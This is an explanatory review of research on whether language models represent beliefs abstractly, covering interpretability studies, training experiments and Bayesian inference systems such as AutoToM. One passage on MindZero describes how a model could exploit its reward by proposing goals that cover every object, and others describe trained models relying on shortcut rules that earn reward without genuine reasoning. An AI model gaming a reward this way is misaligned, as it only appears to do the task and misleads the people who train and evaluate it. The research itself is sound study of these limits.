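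Prompts in which Alice's belief is outdated usually have a different answer from prompts in which it is up to date. A head that affects the answer might therefore carry the information that her belief is outdated, or it might carry only the answer, such as "Elm Avenue". To tell which, Sahin and colleagues paired prompts that have the same answer. Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one prompt and watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the other, so the right answer to both is Elm Avenue.

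The researchers then copied one head's output from the first run into the second. If the head carries "Elm Avenue", this should change nothing. If it carries the information that the belief is outdated, the model should start to treat Alice's belief in the second story as outdated too. It should then shift towards Juniper Lane, the wrong answer to both prompts. The causal mediation score measures this shift:

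score = (logit of predicted answer − logit of correct answer, after patching) − (the same difference before patching).

For example, if Juniper Lane's logit is 6 lower than Elm Avenue's before patching and 3 lower afterwards, the head's score is −3 − (−6) = 3.

Other pairs changed the answer but not Alice's awareness, and these identified heads that help retrieve the answer. The two groups of heads were largely separate. Most of the heads that responded to a difference between belief and reality were in layers 29 to 35, while most of the retrieval heads were in layers 36 to 46. When a pair changed both this difference and the answer, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when each was changed alone, with a correlation of .98 across all 1,920 heads.

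The divergence heads were also much the same in all three tasks. Heads' effects correlated at .90 between beliefs and code, .85 between photographs and code, and .76 between beliefs and photographs. Similar wording doesn't seem to explain this, because the belief and photograph prompts tell similar stories but had the lowest correlation. But most heads have almost no effect in any task, so these correlations mainly reflect whether the same few heads matter, and don't show that those heads do the same thing each time.

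Steering tests this more directly. For each task, Sahin and colleagues calculated how the average outputs of 22 divergence heads differed between outdated and up-to-date prompts. They then used the resulting pattern from one task to push the model towards the wrong answer in another. The table gives the effects beyond those of a random pattern of the same size. Percentages are relative to the effect of the pattern from the prompts' own task.

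| Prompts | Belief pattern | Photograph pattern | Code pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 20.9 logits (100%) | 23.2 logits (111%) | 15.6 logits (75%) |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A pattern derived from photographs shifted answers about Alice's belief at least as much as one derived from beliefs. The patterns had almost no effect when the researchers assigned them to the wrong heads among the 22. Transfer to the photograph and code tasks was weaker, especially from code to photographs, so each of these tasks seems to involve something that patterns from the other tasks lack. There is little sign of anything similar for beliefs, at least in these 22 heads.

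The shifts are large, but a large shift in logits doesn't always change the answer. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues steered the model just before most of its retrieval heads to make false beliefs look like true ones. This moved the logits by 13.5 on average but led the model to choose the other location in only 5% of cases.

That experiment tested how the two groups of heads work together. Before steering, the retrieval heads drew more information from the truck's old location when Alice had not seen it move, and more from its current location when she had. Steering reversed this. The divergence signal therefore seems to determine where the retrieval heads get their information. It must also work in other ways, because restoring the retrieval heads' original search patterns undid only 21% of the steering effect for false beliefs and 58% for true ones.

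### What the divergence heads might be registering

In the stories, the outdated location always comes before the current one, so the divergence heads might register only whether to answer with the first place or the second. Sahin and colleagues checked this in Python programs, where they could move the answer without changing whether the list was a copy. In 144 programs, the heads' outputs depended much more on whether the list was a copy than on any measure of position. When the answer was in the same position in both programs of a pair, patching still had at least about 90% of its usual effect. These checks make a purely positional explanation unlikely for code, but nobody has run them on the stories.

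Another experiment used programs in which one list was a copy and another was a second name for the original. A copy can be out of date overall even if the element in the question never changed. The heads' outputs differed between copies and second names but showed no clear difference between changed and unchanged elements. If this holds for stories, the heads' outputs may reflect that Alice is no longer following events, rather than that she is wrong about the truck.

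Patching gave similar results in Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, for beliefs and photographs, but Sahin and colleagues steered only Qwen. They point out that a model could use template strategies on their simple, regular prompts, although these templates would have to be quite abstract. They didn't test desires, intentions, beliefs about beliefs, or the more varied stories of ExploreToM. Because there were only two possible locations, they also couldn't tell a real pointer from a general bias towards one of them.

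The study doesn't rule out machinery specific to beliefs. In Qwen, 49 heads had a statistically significant effect for beliefs and only 19 for photographs, so at least 30 were significant for beliefs alone. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the belief test used more prompts and had a lower threshold, and because Gemma had more significant heads for photographs (47) than for beliefs (38). An earlier version of the work, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), concluded that the results argue against mechanisms specific to minds. The later paper leaves open that models also use belief-specific computations.

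### Looking up what somebody believes

A signal that Alice's belief is outdated doesn't specify what she believes. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models find the content of a belief. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and also tested a larger Llama model and the Qwen model that Sahin and colleagues used.

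Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, it does so in four steps:

1. It labels Bob, the jar and the beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the label "second drink".
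3. At the end of the question, it matches the labels for Carla and the cup with the stored ones and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses the label "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the last two steps a lookback. The model puts one copy of a label next to some information and another copy where it will use that information, and an attention head connects the two. This lets the model store a story in a usable form before the question appears.

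The best evidence comes from a patch that produces an answer correct for neither prompt. In a second story, Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the jar with something else. The correct answer about Carla's cup is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the last token's activations from this story into the original one. When they did this in a late layer, the model answered "tea", so the activations there already held the word itself. When they did it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, as we should expect if those layers hold the label "first drink".

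Another lookback handles what characters can see. By default, Bob doesn't know what is in Carla's cup, so the right answer to a question about what he believes it contains is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses that sentence to retrieve information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues are less certain about exactly what the model retrieves.

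These labels are abstract in the sense that they don't depend on content, since "second drink" works equally well for coffee and tea. But the main experiments used only 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so they explain its successes but not its failures. In the stories described here, each container is also filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no idea. The model therefore doesn't have to choose between a character's outdated belief and the current facts.

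Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal determines whether the model retrieves the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then retrieves it. The two accounts fit together well, but the combination is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it in Qwen, where both groups found their mechanisms.

### One selector for beliefs, paintings and yesterday

Steele and colleagues' experiments with Anna's cup support a similar separation. One part of the activations holds a colour, and another part, the selector, at the end of the question, determines whether the model reports Anna's colour or the real one. The researchers patched the selector from a text about a different object and colour into a question about the cup. In every case, the model switched between Anna's colour and the cup's real colour, and never gave the colour from the other text. The selector therefore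 seems to encode whose version to report, but not the colour itself.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) extended this work. A cup can be blue in reality but green in a painting, in somebody's belief, yesterday, or if things were different. The researchers found a selector for one of these contexts and applied it to the others. On a scale where 0 means no better than a random pattern and 1 means full control, transfer averaged between .71 and .89 in three models. Belief wasn't especially separate from the other contexts.

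This result, from a different method and different models, agrees with the finding that machinery for beliefs also handles photographs. However, the three models have only about 3 billion parameters each, and Steele and colleagues found in their other paper that models of this size couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character saw. The evidence for a shared selector therefore mainly concerns beliefs stated outright in the text.

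Another of their results may help explain why models can identify what somebody knows and then fail to use it. They gave the Qwen model in this group an object's colour and a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. One part of the activations completely controlled the model's answer about the colour but had no effect on its answer about who would get the object. A different part controlled the answer about who would get it and had only a weak effect on the answer about the colour. These effects were less clearly separated in a second model. If models store beliefs in the same way, they could correctly answer that Mary doesn't know about the mouldy chips and still predict her behaviour from something else. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiment tested colours, not beliefs.

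### Disabling units that respond to theory-of-mind stories

The studies so far start from one narrow task. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked more broadly whether models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic language, which includes irony and other cases where a speaker means something different from the literal words.

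Across 48 open models, average accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks had a correlation of .68 with average accuracy on pragmatic tasks. Theory-of-mind accuracy also predicted pragmatic accuracy better than scores on two general language tests did, even after the researchers controlled for each model's size and whether it had extra training after the initial stage. This suggests that the correlation does not arise only because larger models are better at most things.

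The researchers then used a method from brain imaging to study activations inside 20 of the models. They compared activations on stories that require reasoning about minds with activations on control stories, some of which were about outdated photographs and other records. In each model, they selected the units (individual numbers in each layer's output) that differed most between the two kinds of story, taking at most 1% of all units. They set these units to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of units that responded about equally to both kinds of story.

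Disabling the selected theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatic language slightly more than disabling the comparison units did. On the scale of the study's statistical model, theory-of-mind performance fell by .25, which was .06 more than with the comparison units, and pragmatic-language performance fell by .30, which was .07 more. For a model that starts at 60% correct, this is a drop of roughly 6 or 7 percentage points, only 1 or 2 points more than disabling the comparison units would cause.

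General language scores didn't clearly fall, but the researchers couldn't establish that pragmatic language scores fell more. The extra damage came mainly from units they had identified using stories about beliefs and economic games. Units identified using stories about what speakers mean didn't have the predicted effect on pragmatic tasks.

Disabling the selected units also impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are and how they change. The researchers had chosen units that responded differently to stories about minds, but these units seem to be used for more than reasoning about minds, which fits Sahin and colleagues' results. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared social mechanisms suggestive, and the small effects justify that caution.

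### A head that seems specific to beliefs

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a possible counterexample. Their system uses AI agents to design and run experiments on other models. In one experiment, a model is told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The model then has to say either where James believes the final is or where it really is.

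In Pythia-1B, a small open model, disabling a single attention head cut accuracy on what people believe from 86% to 34%. Accuracy on the facts was still 71%, and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed. Disabling a few other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% but raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

These heads clearly do different jobs, but the jobs may not be specific to beliefs. The model can report what James believes just by repeating "Los Angeles" from the prompt, but to report the facts it has to ignore the prompt and use what it learned in training. One head might copy from the prompt while the others suppress copying. A useful control would replace James with a misprinted poster that gives the wrong city. If disabling the first head impaired answers about the poster as much as answers about James, that head would not be specific to beliefs.

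There is also independent evidence that Pythia models have little ability to reason about beliefs. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found that the models performed at chance on false-belief stories, whatever their size.

### Representations that shift when they shouldn't

If a model represents Alice's belief abstractly, the representation should hold up when the wording changes. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by probing models of different sizes with different prompts. Larger models and those with additional training represented beliefs better, and control tasks indicated that the probes were detecting real structure. But changes to the prompt could impair the representations even when the meaning stayed the same. Targeted edits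 to the activations could strengthen the representations.

This is an invariance test inside the model, and the models partly failed it. The failure is hard to interpret because a probe may do worse when information has moved or changed form, even if the model can still use it. Steele and colleagues' selector was more stable in the one model where they tested this. When derived from sentences with "believes", it also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

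Rivière and colleagues found a more revealing instability in the answers of OLMo 2 13B, an open model that did better on false beliefs than the Pythia models. In their stories, one character moves an object and another either sees this or doesn't. The researchers asked about the character who moved it, who always knows where it is, so the model's answer should not depend on whether the other character was watching. But the model favoured the old location more when the other character had missed the move. The word "thinks" in the question had a similar effect.

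GPT-3.5 made the same kind of error when it predicted that Mark would look in the wrong place for a cat he had just moved himself. A general divergence signal could explain this. If the signal indicates that somebody in the story has an outdated belief, but the model doesn't reliably link it to the right person, the model will also attribute outdated beliefs to people who know the truth. Sahin and colleagues didn't test whether the divergence heads distinguish between characters, and left that for future work. The labels that Prakash and colleagues found do distinguish between characters, at least in stories with two people and two containers.

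### Does a general mechanism count as part of a theory of mind?

The divergence heads seem to be abstract in the sense that they don't depend on content, but they don't seem to be specific to minds. Whether they are part of a theory of mind depends partly on what we require a theory of mind to be.

One reason to include the divergence heads is that any theory of mind has to keep an outdated belief separate from the facts. If a model uses these heads to do that whenever it reasons about beliefs, they are part of how it understands people, even if it also uses them for photographs. The brain-imaging evidence is disputed, so people may also rely on general abilities for this.

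Evidence from human brains also gives a reason to doubt that models solve the task as people do. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study of the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that responds strongly to stories about beliefs. Its activity reflected what a person believed but not whether the belief was true. The divergence heads do almost the opposite, registering whether a belief is outdated but not what it is. However, comparing a brain region with a few attention heads is a loose analogy.

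A more basic objection is that a theory of mind has to include principles about minds, such as those that make memo reject a clairvoyant Zoe. A general divergence detector need not include the principle that people learn about events by seeing or hearing about them, or that they act on what they believe.

A model could still apply such principles before the divergence heads act. Earlier computation has to determine that Alice's belief is outdated because she drove away, that a photograph is outdated because somebody took it too early, and that a list is outdated because it is a copy. These are different kinds of knowledge, and only the first is about minds. Sahin and colleagues patched and steered activations at the end of the prompt, when much of this computation may already have happened. Prakash and colleagues' visibility lookback covers a small part of it, but their stories state who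 can observe whom. Steele and colleagues showed that models' answers depend on what a character saw, but they didn't locate the step where this happens. If models have a general theory of how people form beliefs, it is probably in this part of the computation, which researchers understand least.

None of the patching studies covers desires or costs either, but the same methods could. Researchers could look for activations in the fruit-room story that carry the information that only the far option has something Jason likes. They could then patch those activations into a festival story where the model would otherwise predict that he chooses the early film. If the model then predicted that he would wait for the late film, and activations that carried only "basket" or "far" didn't have this effect, the model would be using some of the same internal information in both settings, as well as giving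 matching answers.

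## Can training or added structure make social reasoning carry over?

Nobody has yet found a general theory of minds inside a language model, but researchers can try to add one to the model or supply one from outside. They can train the model on questions about minds and check whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar stories, or they can have the model read the story and use a separate program to make the inference.

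### Rewarding right answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each training question, usually with its reasoning, and a program rewards the correct ones. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight responses are right. A right response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average is .25 and the standard deviation is about .43. Each right response therefore gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the two right ones.

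The program checks the final answer but not the reasoning. A model that names the last container in the story gets the same reward as one that works out what Sally saw, if both are right. The reward therefore doesn't discourage a shortcut that works on all the training questions.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found signs that gains from training do not carry over to new tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on every combination of three tests: Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Scores rose sharply on the tests used in training, for example from 27% to 91.5% on FANToM. But on OpenToM, which they kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

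The skill didn't even carry over to new questions about the same conversations. The model trained only on FANToM had been trained on yes-or-no questions. When it had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%.

The strangest result came from Hi-ToM, whose questions involve different numbers of nested beliefs. A first-order question is "Where does Emma think the beans are?", and a second-order question is "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks the beans are?" After training on the first three orders, the model did best on the fourth, which it had not been trained on.

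| Order of belief | Before training | After training on orders 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 94.2% |

Zhong and colleagues later found a rule that probably explains much of this. The rule is to answer with the place where the object was when the outermost person in the question left the scene. It doesn't depend on anyone else in the chain, but it is right for 95% of Hi-ToM questions overall and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

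The rule can't be the whole explanation, though. Sarangi and Salam also trained a model only on fourth-order questions, and its first-order score fell to 35%. The rule also works on most first-order questions, so that model must have learned something else.

### Training on questions without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues audited eight datasets before choosing any for training. They tested crude rules and measured how strongly surface features, such as the length of an answer option, were associated with the right answer. They flagged ToMi and the three datasets that Sarangi and Salam had used. In ExploreToM, two rules together answered 87% of questions. One rule was to name the only or most prominent room in the story, and the other was to name the last container.

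Some of the flagged rules are valid ways to answer the question rather than shortcuts. In ToMi, for example, one rule is to name the final container when a question contains "really" or "now". These questions are about where an object is, not what somebody believes, so the final container is the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues then trained the 7B model that Sarangi and Salam had used, but on datasets that passed the audit. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the correct answer without writing out any reasoning. OpenToM consists of stories, mostly about someone moving an object, and ToMATO consists of conversations.

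| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first-order | The same kind | 50.7% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| | Second-order | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| ToMATO, first-order | The same kind | 73.0% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| | Second-order | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| OpenToM, household | The same kind | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| | Hospital | 45.3% | 75.3% | 87.7% |
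| | Museum | 47.0% | 76.0% | 88.7% |
| | Airport or aeroplane | 46.7% | 76.7% | 88.3% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning did almost as well in the three new settings as in the household, while the fine-tuned model lost about 7 points. The pattern was similar on a test that combines video and text. Models trained on scenes in an apartment were tested on five themed settings, including the Wild West and outer space, which *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* had also used to test transfer. In these settings, the average score fell by 2.4 points for models trained with reinforcement learning and by 7.3 for fine-tuned models.

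These results are good evidence that the model wasn't relying on household words. They are weaker evidence of a theory of mind, because the hospital stories keep the household plots and questions. A rule about plots could carry over just as well. For example, the Hi-ToM rule would work unchanged in a hospital version of Hi-ToM.

Zhong and colleagues' sensitivity test helps here. After small edits meant to reverse the right answer, the reinforcement-trained model scored 81.2% on OpenToM, down from 89.1%. The fine-tuned model fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. If a model gets a share *a* of the originals right and a share *b* of the edited versions, the share of its original successes that survived the edit is at least

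(*a* + *b* − 1) / *a*.

The figure is 79% for reinforcement learning and 59% for fine-tuning. So the reinforcement-trained model usually changed its answer when a detail such as "like" became "dislike", whereas a rule based only on who left the room would give the same answer.

Second-order questions required the model to do more than handle new scenarios, since it had trained only on first-order questions. Its second-order score on OpenToM rose by 29 points but remained 21 points below its first-order score. About half of the genuine mistakes that Zhong and colleagues examined in their trained models came from losing track of the relevant person or object, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. A model that does this will still be right whenever the two people believe the same thing, so some of the 74.3% may not reflect reasoning about nested beliefs.

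### Why the two studies disagree

Training data seems to explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. They used the same base model and similar rewards, but Sarangi and Salam trained only on datasets that Zhong and colleagues later flagged. When Zhong and colleagues trained on one of those datasets, they got the same kind of failure. The score on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, while the score on Hi-ToM, which was not used in training, fell from 43.6% to 35.3%.

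The studies also used different algorithms, and Zhong and colleagues set the learning rate 40 times higher. These differences can't explain why their own method failed on ExploreToM, but they may have contributed to its success elsewhere.

The disagreement is also smaller than the headline results suggest. Sarangi and Salam looked for transfer to an entirely different test, whereas Zhong and colleagues' best results come from variations on the training test. When Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM and tested on other datasets, the score on ToMATO rose only from 67.5% to 70.4%. The score on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% to 71.0%, but that gain is hard to interpret because two crude rules get 87% on that test.

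### Training that targets the connections

A model can correctly identify what somebody believes and still fail to predict what that person will do. To address this, *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write an if–then rule before answering. For the story about Noor and the oat milk, the rule might be "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte."

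Across four tests and five sizes of Qwen model, this raised the average score to 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning. The test questions came from the same four datasets as the training questions, and two of them, Hi-ToM and ToMi, are among those Zhong and colleagues flagged. The study therefore doesn't show whether the skill carries over to anything new.

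A response gets full reward if it has the right answer and the right format, which includes the word "if" followed by some text. The reward doesn't depend on whether the rule is sound or whether the model used it. Oh and colleagues also gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters mostly helped it, but rules from smaller models lowered its accuracy, even though training had improved the smaller models' own scores on most of the tests. The smaller models had evidently learned to give better answers without learning to write rules that another model could use.

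Researchers can also test what carries over without any training, by putting a solved example in the prompt. Saxena and colleagues gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS one solved question before each question from SimpleToM, the test with the mouldy chips. With an example from a different kind of scenario, the model predicted behaviour correctly 73.4% of the time, about as often as with an example from the same kind. It judged behaviour correctly 26.8% of the time when the scenarios matched and 42.2% when they differed. The matching example may have led the model to copy an answer that didn't fit the new question.

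Training on whole interactions has had more mixed results. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained models with 4 billion parameters in six negotiation and coordination environments. Skills carried over between structurally related interactions, but some other kinds of training interfered with one another. We should expect abstract learning to transfer according to structure, but the models may have carried over a bargaining strategy rather than an understanding of the other side.

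### Leaving the inference to a separate program

The alternative to training is to use the language model for only part of the work. PDDL-MIND takes over the tracking of events, and *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also takes over the inference about minds.

One of its test stories is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM proceeds roughly as follows:

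1. A language model identifies whose mind the question is about, and extracts the events and facts from the story.
2. It chooses the variables that seem necessary, such as the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes.
3. It proposes possible values for the hidden variables, for example that she believes the roses are fresh or that she believes they are damaged.
4. It estimates how likely each value is given the others, including how likely Kavya would be to use the roses if she thought they were damaged.
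5. An ordinary program combines these estimates by Bayes' rule into a probability for each answer.
6. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds a variable or an earlier event and calculates again.

To decide when to stop, AutoToM gives each set of variables a utility:

utility = −entropy − 0.02 × number of hidden variables.

Entropy measures uncertainty and is 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. In Kavya's case, the first set of variables left out her action and gave a 50% probability that she believed the roses were fresh. Its utility was −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. After AutoToM added her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability rose to 97% and the utility to −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195, so AutoToM answered.

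Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM with GPT-4o as the language model, and compared it with GPT-4o alone.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 72.5% |

The gains were largest on questions that require working backwards from a long series of actions. On BigToM's true-belief questions that require reasoning forwards from what a person sees, AutoToM scored 91%, slightly below GPT-4o alone at 96%.

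### Why its answers should agree

A system like AutoToM uses the same forward model to infer beliefs and to predict actions. In a simple case, where beliefs and goals are independent, the two calculations are

P(belief | action) ∝ Σ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief) × P(goal), summed over goals,

P(action) = Σ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief) × P(goal), summed over beliefs and goals.

Predicting what Jason will do and inferring why he did it depend on the same three quantities. If the language model estimates that Jason would probably cross the room for an orange, that estimate affects both the prediction and the inference. The estimate may be wrong, but the two will agree, so such a system would pass the consistency test that GPT-4o struggled with, provided that it used the same estimates throughout.

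AutoToM doesn't guarantee that social reasoning will carry over. It chooses variables separately for each question, so an inference may include a goal that a prediction leaves out. Its published prompts also word the forward model in different ways. In one, the language model judges whether a single action is likely given a belief and a goal, and in another, it judges whether one action is better than an alternative. Its answers could be inconsistent. Keeping one set of variables and one table of estimates for each story would solve the problem.

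### Where surface content still gets in

Bayes' rule is the same whether a story is about fruit or films, but the probabilities that go into it might differ. Suppose Jason is equally likely to like only oranges or both apples and oranges, and he believes that the near box holds apples and the far basket holds oranges. A language model estimates that he would go to the basket with probability .95 if he liked only oranges and .10 if he liked both. If he goes to the basket, the probability that he likes only oranges is .95 / (.95 + .10), or about 90%.

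Now suppose the same model treats waiting for a film as hardly a burden, and estimates that Alex would choose the late film with probability .50 if he liked both genres. The corresponding inference is .95 / (.95 + .50), or 66%. The same calculation therefore gives different answers in the two stories. GPT-4o's predictions suggest that this could happen, since about half the time it predicted that Alex would choose the late film when both films appealed to him equally.

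The language model can also make errors when it translates the story. One of AutoToM's prompts tells the model that a treasure chest and a container are different objects because the words differ. If a story used both words for the same box, the model could therefore treat it as two objects.

The translation also has to record who knows what. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave a Bayesian system a separate record of the information available to each character. They then changed where an object went and who could see it move in 50 Hi-ToM scenarios. When the character hadn't seen the move, accuracy about the character's belief was 22% without these records and 99% with them. Both versions always tracked the object's real location correctly. A system can thus calculate correctly and still give the wrong answer because it treats a character as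 having information that only the reader has.

Some of AutoToM's prompts contain hints that suit particular tests. One hint is that someone who wants to hinder another person is likely to move an object away from where that person wants it. This is useful in MuMA-ToM, where people help or hinder each other by moving objects, but it is of little use in a scenario about a film festival. The hint also makes good results on MuMA-ToM weaker evidence that AutoToM would work in other settings.

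Other researchers' tests are more informative about this, although they used weaker language models. Zhong and colleagues ran AutoToM with the 7B model on OpenToM, which was not among the five tests AutoToM's developers reported. AutoToM raised the model's score from 46.4% to 56.9%, well below the 89.1% it reached after reinforcement learning. The comparison favours reinforcement learning, because only that method included training on OpenToM questions. Still, the 10-point gain suggests that AutoToM can help in a new setting but can't make up for a language model that interprets or judges situations badly.

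### Other people as short programs

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) question whether predicting behavior always requires inferring beliefs and desires. They point out that we can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing just by knowing the usual routine, without knowing where that person is going.

The ROTE system uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could explain an agent's observed behaviour. If a robot picks up a toy, for example, one program might tidy toys in the bedroom and another might put them on chairs in the living room. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that fit the observed actions. It assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and divides ε evenly among the others. With five possible actions and ε = .1, a single action that fits one program but not the other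 changes the odds between them by a factor of .9 / .025 = 36.

ROTE predicted actions up to 50% better than AutoToM and two other methods in a grid world and a household simulator. It also predicted human players' moves in the grid world about as well as people did. Some of the grid-world behaviour came from ten hand-written programs, which presumably helped ROTE because it looks for programs. But this can't explain all of ROTE's success, because the household behaviour came from a language model and some of the grid-world moves came from people.

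ROTE can reuse a program in a new environment, which is a kind of abstraction, but the program describes a routine. If Jason has walked to the basket every day, the program "go to the basket" predicts tomorrow's walk well. It doesn't predict a change when somebody tells him that the box now holds oranges, unless it happens to include what he has heard. The main difference from memo, the language that Chandra and colleagues propose as a theory of mind, is that memo programs have to specify what people know and want.

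### Training a model to do the inference itself

AutoToM is slow, averaging about 30 language model calls and 11,000 tokens per question. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a small model to reach similar conclusions in one step.

The model watches somebody act, proposes several goals and gives each a probability *q*. No one tells it the true goal. Its reward is

Σ *q* × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ *q* log *q*,

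where a planning program or another language model estimates how likely the actions and goals are. For any given set of proposed goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. The training therefore rewards inferences that agree with a forward model, and not just answers that match a key.

A model can exploit this reward by proposing that somebody wants every object in the house, which makes picking up any of them look likely. The second term reduces this problem by giving such goals a low prior probability.

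In the household simulator, an assistant has to work out what someone is doing and help. Before training, an assistant using Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, made the task 2.3% faster. After training, it made the task 19.1% faster in apartments the model hadn't seen. With 12 human participants, the trained model made tasks 19.7% faster, close to the 23.4% for Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash.

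New apartments are a modest test of abstractness, because the kinds of goals stay the same. The researchers trained separate models for the grid world and the household, and didn't test whether either model's skill carried over to the other setting. They also didn't ask the trained model to predict actions, so we don't know whether it learned the forward model or only which goals usually go with which actions.

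### Whose theory is it?

Much of the theory of mind behind AutoToM's successes comes from its designers. They specified that observations lead to beliefs and that beliefs and goals lead to actions, and they wrote the program that combines the estimates. In Chandra and colleagues' terms, the designers supplied much of the general theory, θ, while the language model builds the model of each situation, μ.

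But AutoToM still relies on the language model to judge how likely someone with a given belief and goal is to act in a certain way, which is the core of action prediction. If those judgements depend on familiar wording, so will AutoToM's answers. AutoToM's success shows that GPT-4o can make many useful small judgements about people, but not that it combines them as AutoToM does when it answers on its own.

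Training differs from added structure because the model answers without outside help, so whatever it has learned must be in its weights. The evidence that it has learned a general theory is still limited. What it learned carried over well to new settings for the same plots, partly to nested beliefs, and only slightly to a different kind of test.

None of these studies used the fruit and film stories, which would be a useful test of both approaches. Researchers could train a model only on the fruit problems and see whether it weighs waiting against films correctly. With AutoToM, they could use a fixed formula for reward minus cost instead of the language model's estimates of what people would do. If the answers corresponded across the two stories only after this change, the problem would be the language model's judgements of what a walk or a wait is worth. If they still didn't correspond,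 the problem would more likely be how the model had translated the stories.
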